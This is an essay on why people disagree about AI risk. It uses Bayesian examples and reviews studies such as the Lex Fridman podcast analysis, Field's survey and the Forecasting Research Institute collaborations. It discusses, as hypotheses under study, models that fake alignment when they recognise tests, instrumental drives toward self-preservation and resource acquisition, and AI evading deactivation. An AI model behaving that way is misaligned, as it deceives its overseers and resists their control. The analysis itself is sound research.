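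Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that preferences are personal but resist the idea that probabilities are. The standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Economists don't call someone irrational for preferring tea to coffee, and Bayes' rule doesn't make different starting probabilities irrational either. It only covers how people should revise the probabilities they have. Morris also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. If everyone had a common prior, the theorem implies that apparently rational people could never publicly disagree, but they often do.

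The best reply to Morris comes from Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, who asks where people think their priors came from. Two astronomers have the same data, but one believes the universe is finite and the other believes it is infinite. If they attribute their disagreement to different priors, each has to believe that whatever produced their own prior was sensitive to the real size of the universe, and that whatever produced the other's was not. Neither can say that they inherited different temperaments, because the genes a child gets from its parents don't depend on the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

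The argument also applies to AI. A researcher who realises that she is pessimistic about AI because she is pessimistic about everything should trust her prior less. If her pessimism comes from experience, it rests on information she can describe to others. But Hanson assumes that a rational person's prior must be consistent with her beliefs about how she came to have it, and someone who thinks any coherent prior is rational can reject that assumption. He also doesn't say which prior the two astronomers should adopt instead.

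Economists also have practical reasons to assume common priors. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, object that once a model allows different priors, it places virtually no limit on how far people's beliefs can differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the idea that "anything can happen" without a common prior. Either way, the assumption's convenience in a model doesn't oblige people to share priors. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, despite its title, concedes that a long search turns up little argument about whether people's entire priors should be the same.

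Even a common prior may not be enough. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and only on the basis of truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior, reason correctly and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because one of these assumptions fails. At least one of these assumptions probably fails in the debate about AI, where each side often suspects the other of bias.

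### How shared facts can leave people apart

People can share the same facts and still be right, by their own standards, to disagree. This is easier to show than Aumann's theorem that people with different facts may have to agree.

Chloe, David and Emma each start with a probability of 50% that a model is aligned. All three accept that it behaved well in a set of tests. To revise their views, they need two likelihoods, which are the probability of this good behavior if the model is aligned and its probability if the model is misaligned. They agree on 0.9 for an aligned model but disagree about a misaligned one. Chloe says 0.3, because she expects bad goals to show in a model's behavior. David says 0.9, because he thinks a misaligned model would pretend to be aligned. Emma says 0.95, because she thinks a model with something to hide would be especially careful.

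By Bayes' rule, Chloe's new probability that the model is aligned is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

By the same calculation, David stays at 50% and Emma drops to about 49%. The table also shows what their estimates would be after ten sets of tests with good results, if each set counted as independent evidence, and after a single set with a bad result.

| | Chance of good behaviour if misaligned | After one good result | After ten good results | After one bad result |
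|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 0.3 | 75% | over 99.99% | 12.5% |
| David | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Emma | 0.95 | 49% | 37% | 67% |

The more facts Chloe, David and Emma share, the more they disagree. Chloe becomes almost certain, David learns nothing and Emma grows steadily more worried. Telling each other their conclusions may not help, because they don't have a common prior in Aumann's sense. They started with the same probability that the model is aligned and agree about how an aligned model would behave, but they disagree about how a misaligned one would.

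People who share the same facts can still criticise each other's likelihoods. For example, if good behaviour counts slightly against alignment, as Emma thinks, then bad behaviour has to count in favour of it. She might accept this, reasoning that a scheming model would never slip up, or she might decide that 0.95 was too high.

Different starting points cause less lasting disagreement than different likelihoods. Suppose two people both accept Chloe's likelihoods, but one starts at 10% and the other at 90%. After one good result, they are at 25% and 96%. After five, they are at 96% and over 99.9%, and hardly disagree.

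In *Diverging Opinions* (2012), Andreoni and Mylovanov observe that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and become polarised over time, and that their disagreements persist even when everybody knows about them. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp show in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that such polarisation can be rational, although psychologists have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. If two people agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, it has to move them in the same direction. But when the meaning of the evidence depends on another question, two people who answer that question differently can move in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

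In the example, the further question could be whether a misaligned model would recognise a test. Suppose all three accept that a misaligned model would behave well with a probability of 0.3 if it couldn't recognise the test, and 0.95 if it could. Chloe is sure that it couldn't, Emma is sure that it could, and David thinks there is about a 92% chance that it could. These beliefs produce the likelihoods in the table. They would then do better to investigate whether models can recognise tests than to repeat the same tests.

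Jern, Chang and Kemp also ran an experiment in which people tended to revise their beliefs much as this account predicts. So some real polarisation may be reasonable, though this would be hard to show for any particular dispute. Someone who wants to protect a favourite conclusion can usually find another belief that protects it.

People who see the same evidence can continue to disagree, however much of it they see, if they are unsure how likely it would be under each hypothesis. Older theorems predict eventual agreement when people know those likelihoods, but *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that this result is fragile. Suppose a model behaves well in 90% of an endless series of tests. Everyone eventually learns the 90% rate, but it could come from an aligned model that sometimes blunders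 or a misaligned one that sometimes lets its real goals show. Suppose also that two people start out thinking there is a 50% chance the model is aligned. If one thinks aligned models are four times as likely as misaligned ones to have that rate, she ends at 80%, while the other, who thinks both kinds are equally likely to have it, stays at 50%. More tests wouldn't bring them closer, because they would only confirm the 90% rate.

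Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz prove that, under conditions they specify, even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can leave people in large disagreement after infinitely many observations. Their result may help explain why, as Narayanan and Kapoor noticed, each side in the debate about AI seems to grow more certain as evidence accumulates.

### What the baseline would have to contain

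Chloe, David and Emma would be bound to agree only if they shared more than the test results. They would also need the same definition of "aligned", the same starting probability, and the same likelihoods for those results, which depend on causal beliefs about how models behave when someone is watching. Anyone with private evidence would have to share it, or the three would have to exchange opinions under all of Aumann's conditions. Once they agreed on all this, the only question left to argue about would be what to do.

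Chloe, David and Emma can make progress without agreeing about what the earlier tests showed. Suppose they design a test that they all think no model could recognise, and agree before running it that an aligned model would pass with a probability of 0.9 and a misaligned one with a probability of 0.3. If the model passes, Chloe's probability that it is aligned rises from 75% to 90%, David's from 50% to 75%, and Emma's from 49% to 74%. The gap between Chloe and Emma shrinks from 26 percentage points to 16, and if the model also passes a fresh test of the same kind, the gap falls to about 7.

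## What do people who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Chloe, David and Emma, who are invented, accepted the same test results but disagreed about how a misaligned model would behave. Two studies help show whether real disputes about AI risk are similar. Koçak and colleagues analyzed arguments that prominent people made on a podcast, and Field asked AI experts what they believed and which safety concepts they knew.

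### Finding where two arguments part ways

Koçak and colleagues first posted their study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They analyzed the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which researchers, executives and writers talk for two or three hours. They used all but two of its first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and produced the final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries they extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and sorted the premises by type, from current facts to evaluations. They also added premises that a guest hadn't stated but that the argument depended on. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least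 one unstated premise. Guests left more than 40% of their evaluations unstated, compared with less than 10% of their facts and forecasts.

The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same subject, whether or not the speakers had ever met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions gave 9,182 pairs, after the researchers removed those in which both conclusions came from the same speaker. For each pair, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. They judged 82% of the pairs inconsistent and searched those for divergences, which are points where a claim in one argument is incompatible with a claim in the other.

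Some divergences exist only because of others. Two people who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually will probably also disagree about whether engineers will have time to fix the faults in each generation. If they settled the first question, they would no longer disagree about the second. Koçak and colleagues call a divergence derivative if resolving another one would make it disappear, and a root if it doesn't depend on another.

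People use some kinds of premise far more than others, so a simple count of roots would be misleading. If half the premises in two arguments are factual and people dispute every kind of premise equally often, about half the roots should be factual too. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises, which they treat as a base rate. The table gives the averages for the debates on existential risk and on what AI companions do to human relationships.

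| Premise type | Existential risk: base rate | Existential risk: roots | Relationships: base rate | Relationships: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |

On existential risk, facts are the most common kind of premise, but they are roots only half as often as their share of the premises would predict. Causal beliefs and forecasts make up under 40% of the premises but about two-thirds of the roots. Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so a few unusual conclusions could distort these averages. When the researchers allowed for this, the shortfall in factual roots was still somewhere between 16 and 24 percentage points.

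So if these speakers had agreed on every current fact, about four-fifths of their root disagreements would have remained. Current facts are mostly not what divides people prominent enough to be invited onto the podcast. A project that brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together for months reached a similar conclusion.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who gave separate interviews. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, with developers first building systems as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as the systems get smarter. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, without a general theory of safety. He adds that many developers will be building AI at once, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue.

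Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malicious people. He argues that guaranteeing their safety permanently would require writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which he compares to building a perpetual motion machine. Nobody could try again after an existential catastrophe, as they can after an ordinary security breach.

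The models found seven divergences between the two arguments and classified three as roots:

- **Forecast:** will AI's capabilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal belief:** could good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure?
- **Fact:** people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that pattern apply to a danger that allows no recovery?

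The other four disagreements all come from the forecast. They include whether anyone can rely on guardrails and whether AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine.

At the factual root, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree less about facts than about whether the past is a good guide to AI. LeCun's premise is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy's is that nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. Each could accept the other's premise, and historians could not settle the disagreement by checking the record more carefully. It also seems doubtful that this is a separate root. If the two agreed on whether people could recover from an AI system going rogue, they would have little left to say about countermeasures.

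Even so, the models classified 12 of the 23 premises in the two men's arguments as factual, including claims about turbojets, bioweapons and the impossibility of perpetual motion. If the roots were factual at the same rate, about half of them would be. Only one of the three is, and it is a doubtful case.

Koçak and colleagues say that this isn't a clash of values, since both men treat extinction as unacceptable. That is surely true of extinction, but the models extracted no evaluations, stated or unstated, from either argument, so there were no values to compare. The two men may well differ over how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. People who fly accept both claims about aircraft. Someone who accepted both about AI would still have to decide how small the risk must be for the benefits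 to be worth it.

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by a public-affairs broadcaster, quotes LeCun as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate all the information people receive. This fear makes his causal disagreement with Yampolskiy matter more. A government that feared rogue AI might restrict the most advanced systems to a few closely supervised companies. If LeCun is right, that would remove the variety of systems that keeps people safe and create the concentration of power he fears most.

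People who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may have different dangers in mind. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risk areas that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists, and centralisation of power appeared on 24%.

### A debate about what a relationship is worth

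In the debate on AI companions, by contrast, the models classified every divergence between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman as evaluative. Kuyda says 80% of conversations with Replika's chatbot make users feel better immediately. Huberman says he values and prefers real human interaction, and his argument implies that replacing it with AI would be undesirable even if the AI worked. If that is his view, more data on users' moods wouldn't change his mind.

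Koçak and colleagues write that Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's figures, but he never discussed them. His interview was about AI personas on dating platforms, whereas she was talking about loneliness, so his silence is poor evidence that he accepts her figures.

The table shows that evaluations and definitions exceed their base rates in this debate, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, neither excess is statistically significant. Causal beliefs are still the largest source of roots. A clearer difference is that only 26% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, so the two sides' claims were often compatible.

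In the employment debate, forecasts alone account for 48% of the roots, against a base rate of 19%. In all three debates, factual roots are well below their base rate.

### What the podcast study can miss

Language models might have misread the arguments, so the researchers asked two doctoral students to review 200 of the extracted arguments. Both accepted 196 of them without reservation. But the students compared the arguments with the models' own summaries, so they wouldn't have noticed anything the summaries left out. They also didn't check the models' classification of the divergences, which matters most here.

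The models agreed only moderately on that part. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about 74% of the time, and in 60% of cases they also agreed on which premises clashed. When they found the same conflict, they classified it as the same type about 85% of the time. Random errors of this size would blur the differences between types but are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap could be explained, however, if the models consistently misclassified factual disputes as another type.

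In Koçak and colleagues' published examples, the mistakes seem to go the other way. In one, the economist Paul Krugman said he didn't see robots taking all our jobs, while Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, said software could replace routine office work. The models recorded a factual disagreement about whether AI was already displacing workers, but both statements can be true.

A more serious problem is that none of the five types covers disagreements about epistemic standards. Marc Andreessen, for example, argues that claims about existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore speculation, not science, while Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how a system might deceive its operators, find security flaws and escape. The models classified the main root of this disagreement as factual, but Koçak and colleagues describe it as partly a dispute about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence.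 In a few other cases, the dispute was about whether probability estimates justify action, and they reclassified it as evaluative. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. Some of the roots in the table's first and last rows therefore belong in a category of their own. If so, standards of evidence matter more than the figures suggest, and current facts matter even less.

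Podcast guests are also an unusual group. Fridman chooses them, they are used to defending their views, and they speak to an audience that likes technical explanations. They may leave their values unstated because they expect listeners to share them, and the models could reconstruct an unstated value only on the assumption that the argument was coherent. Ordinary researchers or voters may disagree about other things.

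The method uses models to find contradictions, so it also misses cases where one speaker relies on an idea the other has never heard of. Those gaps only show up if someone asks people what they know.

### When experts haven't met the argument

One such idea underlies the argument pessimists on the podcast made most often about existential risk. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, and would adopt intermediate goals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Five optimists replied, in effect, that it would have no motive to do this. They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, whereas engineers design AI and needn't include them. LeCun says much the same.

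The pessimists think a motive would appear anyway because of instrumental convergence. Suppose a system's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop its deliveries, and to gain control of vans and money, since those would let it deliver more. It has these reasons even though nobody gave it a desire for survival or power. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

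Pointing out that AI didn't evolve doesn't answer this argument, though someone who has never come across it may think it does. Good questions to ask about the argument include whether real systems pursue goals so single-mindedly and whether developers could make obedience the stronger goal, as LeCun proposes.

In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, which suggests that many experts are in this position. The paper's abstract gives a conflicting figure of 21%, but that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Field asked about four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning.

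Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people "can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

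Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, though worry could equally lead people to the research. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, may also account for part of the pattern, since they know the vocabulary from their jobs and were far more worried than everyone else. Some respondents must also have accepted something close to instrumental convergence while barely recognising the term, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

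Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts to see whether arguments changed anyone's mind. Three warned about the dangers of technology: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance.

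Explanations may still have an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest change. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a weak substitute for learning an unfamiliar subject. Some readers objected to the reasoning. One complained that the text extrapolated from a graph, which "anyone with a scientific brain" knows is not allowed. More data points would not have given that reader a reason to trust extrapolation.

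Tests like this also need people who aren't already convinced, and those people may not turn up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was between 40% and 60%. Among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median for a very similar question was 5%.

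Field's 10% response rate also leaves room for bias, since people with strong views on safety may have been more likely to reply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is mildly reassuring, but Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so the sample isn't representative of the field.

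Despite these weaknesses, Field's figures are a reason to doubt that AI experts in general share the concepts the podcast guests use in their arguments.

### What newer surveys add

Like LeCun and Yampolskiy, forecasters who have explained their reasoning disagree about whether people will have the chance to learn from their mistakes. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill 10% of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

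Other surveys report what researchers predict but not why. AI Impacts, a research group, published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The survey also shows how much a forecast can depend on the question's wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so two people quoting these dates might think they disagree by 56 years when they are only citing answers to different questions.

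The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the same kind of catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and another group said that too little is known to make any estimate. This last group and the three professors disagree partly about epistemic standards, namely when a person is entitled to state a probability.

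The best evidence against the podcast study's main finding is an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which found disagreement about what AI can already do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. Similarly, 26% said that AI that can improve itself with little human help exists now, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away.

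These disagreements may still not be about facts. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Two researchers could agree about everything current models can do but disagree about whether that range is wide enough. A poll can't show whether people disagree about the facts or the definition, and this one was small. But many of the podcast interviews are several years old, and some of the guests' predictions now concern existing systems. As more of the predictions come due, people on both sides will need a way to agree on whether they came true.

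## Does structured argument bring the two sides closer?

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave their interviews separately, so neither had to answer the other. People like them might agree if they argued for long enough and someone made sure they listened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested this idea twice.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases took part with superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments. Participants worked on their forecasts together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

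The two groups still finished far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Yet the groups often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035.

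Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test of argument. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause extinction, and thought a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress in AI was hype, so he wasn't ready to argue with them.

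### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design tests or questions that bear on their dispute. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants. All the sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them.

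The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk before they started, and most later attended sessions where they could question experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, which are claims that a person could not change their mind about without also changing their mind about the main question. A moderator usually joined them. Between calls, everyone argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

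The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous wouldn't count.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
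|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but argument doesn't explain all of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The project also had no comparison group of people who followed the news for eight weeks without debating anyone.

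### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which critics of the tournament had suggested, was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. If that were the reason, 80 hours of reading and moderated discussion should have helped.

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Both groups knew that sceptics think that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. They also knew that the concerned side thinks that alignment is hard, progress is fast and competition makes developers careless. The report calls this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement in its summary, and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone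 can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

A reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out one that the group had included in its own list, the claim that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' favourite argument has the opposite structure. If someone assumes that humanity will survive unless five things all go wrong, and gives each a 50% chance, multiplying them gives a 3% chance of extinction. Someone who assumes that humanity will die out unless five things all go right can do the same calculation and get a 3% chance of survival. A participant with the alias Teshi called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Two people with different defaults can discuss every step without noticing that they have set up the problem in opposite ways.

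Changing the other side's mind may also be too demanding a test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such projects about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are the scientists' own impressions. Scientists can also usually run an experiment together, whereas the forecasters had to argue about an event that might be decades away.

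### What could change their minds by 2030?

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, they might be able to name an event that would settle much of their dispute. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four.

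The institute compared the questions using a measure called value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to another one. An event that almost certainly won't happen is worth little as a crux, however startling it would be, and even a likely event is worth nothing if it wouldn't change anyone's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a repository of the project's data, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic. She thought there was a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. But she put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 3% whether or not that happened, so the question had no value for her.

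The calculation starts with a measure of uncertainty. If someone gives an event a probability of p, her uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero if she is certain and highest if p is 50%. Suppose she thinks the crux has a probability of c, and that her forecast of catastrophe would become p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't. The value of information is the amount of uncertainty she expects to lose:

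VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

This standard formula from information theory reproduces the values that Rosenberg and colleagues give for their examples. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would occur would remove all her uncertainty, so the oracle's answer would be worth H(p). Dividing a question's value by H(p) gives its value as a fraction of the oracle's. For each participant's own best question, the median fraction was about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

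Several popular topics scored zero for the median person on both sides. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before release. Even four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models scored zero, although both sides thought the idea mattered. One concerned participant said such a result would be too easy to produce.

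For each side, the most valuable question that would be settled by 2030 was about the opinions of people like themselves. Sceptics would learn most from finding out that superforecasters had become much more worried. Concerned participants would learn most from finding out that at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, but this wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Most participants probably assumed that people whose judgment they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason, and didn't assume this about the other side's experts.

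### The best crux, and why it closes so little of the gap

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous capabilities in leading AI models by the end of 2030. METR, an organisation that tests models for such capabilities, or a similar group would have to conclude that the models could devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other due to be resolved by 2030.

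Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair on this question. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found the capabilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single estimate of 22%, which makes the expected gap about one point smaller than the current one. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the reduction is about 5%.

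An invented example shows why a good crux can do so little to bring the two sides closer. Suppose the concerned side thinks there is a 30% chance of a warning event, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control for a week, and the sceptics think there is a 2% chance. Both sides would become more worried if it happened and less worried if it didn't.

| | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe | Concerned side's risk of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
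|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| The event happens | 2% | 34% | 32 |
| The event doesn't happen | about 0.08% | 14% | 13.9 |

These forecasts are consistent with each side's current estimate. The concerned side expects a 30% chance of ending at 34% and a 70% chance of ending at 14%, which average to its current 20%. The sceptics' figures likewise average to their current 0.12%. The question is also valuable by the institute's standards, worth about 5% as much as an oracle to the concerned side and 9% as much to the sceptics.

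If the event happens, both sides will accept a new and alarming fact and move in the same direction, but they will end up 32 points apart instead of 20. Adding a fact to the baseline can therefore widen a disagreement. The sceptics will still have taken the evidence into account, since their estimate will have risen almost seventeenfold, while the concerned side's will have less than doubled. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement will shrink, because the concerned estimate will be 17 times the sceptical one instead of 167 times. Whether the fact has brought the two sides closer depends on which of these comparisons matters.

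The sides would also disagree about whose estimate was likely to change. The sceptics are almost sure the event won't happen, so they expect the concerned side's estimate to fall to about 14.4% on average. The concerned side expects the sceptics' estimate to rise to about 0.7%. Neither side expects its own estimate to change on average, because if it did, it should have changed the estimate already. Both can therefore welcome the test, since each expects it to move the other side towards its own view.

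Sceptics who put the risk very low can't expect to move far. Someone who puts it at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will push her above 1%. If she did, the average of her possible future estimates would be higher than her current one.

Rosenberg and colleagues also mention that the two sides may seem to disagree about what an event would mean when they are imagining different events. Told that an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless program that technically meets the definition. More exact definitions would help, but can't rule this out.

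The conditional forecasts may not be very reliable. One question was about two separate events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. The concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour. The 17% forecast was lower than their forecast of catastrophe if the events didn't happen. Several also changed their overall forecasts because governments were paying more attention to AI, although concerned participants had often said that particular policies would make little difference.

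### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the two sides had different expectations about the more distant future. But they gave similar odds on one important part of it, whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

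The two sides disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI could cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

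| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Over the whole period, the two groups were only ten points apart. Much of their disagreement seems to be about when AI will do serious harm, which is easy to miss when a question stops at 2100.

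Still, the last row makes the groups look more alike than they are because it combines extinction and widespread misery into one outcome. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the concerned median was 12% and the sceptical median was 0.02%. The groups also disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. No one has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years.

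### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation was that the sides reason differently about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and they pointed out that new technologies usually change the world slowly. Concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves, and they pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

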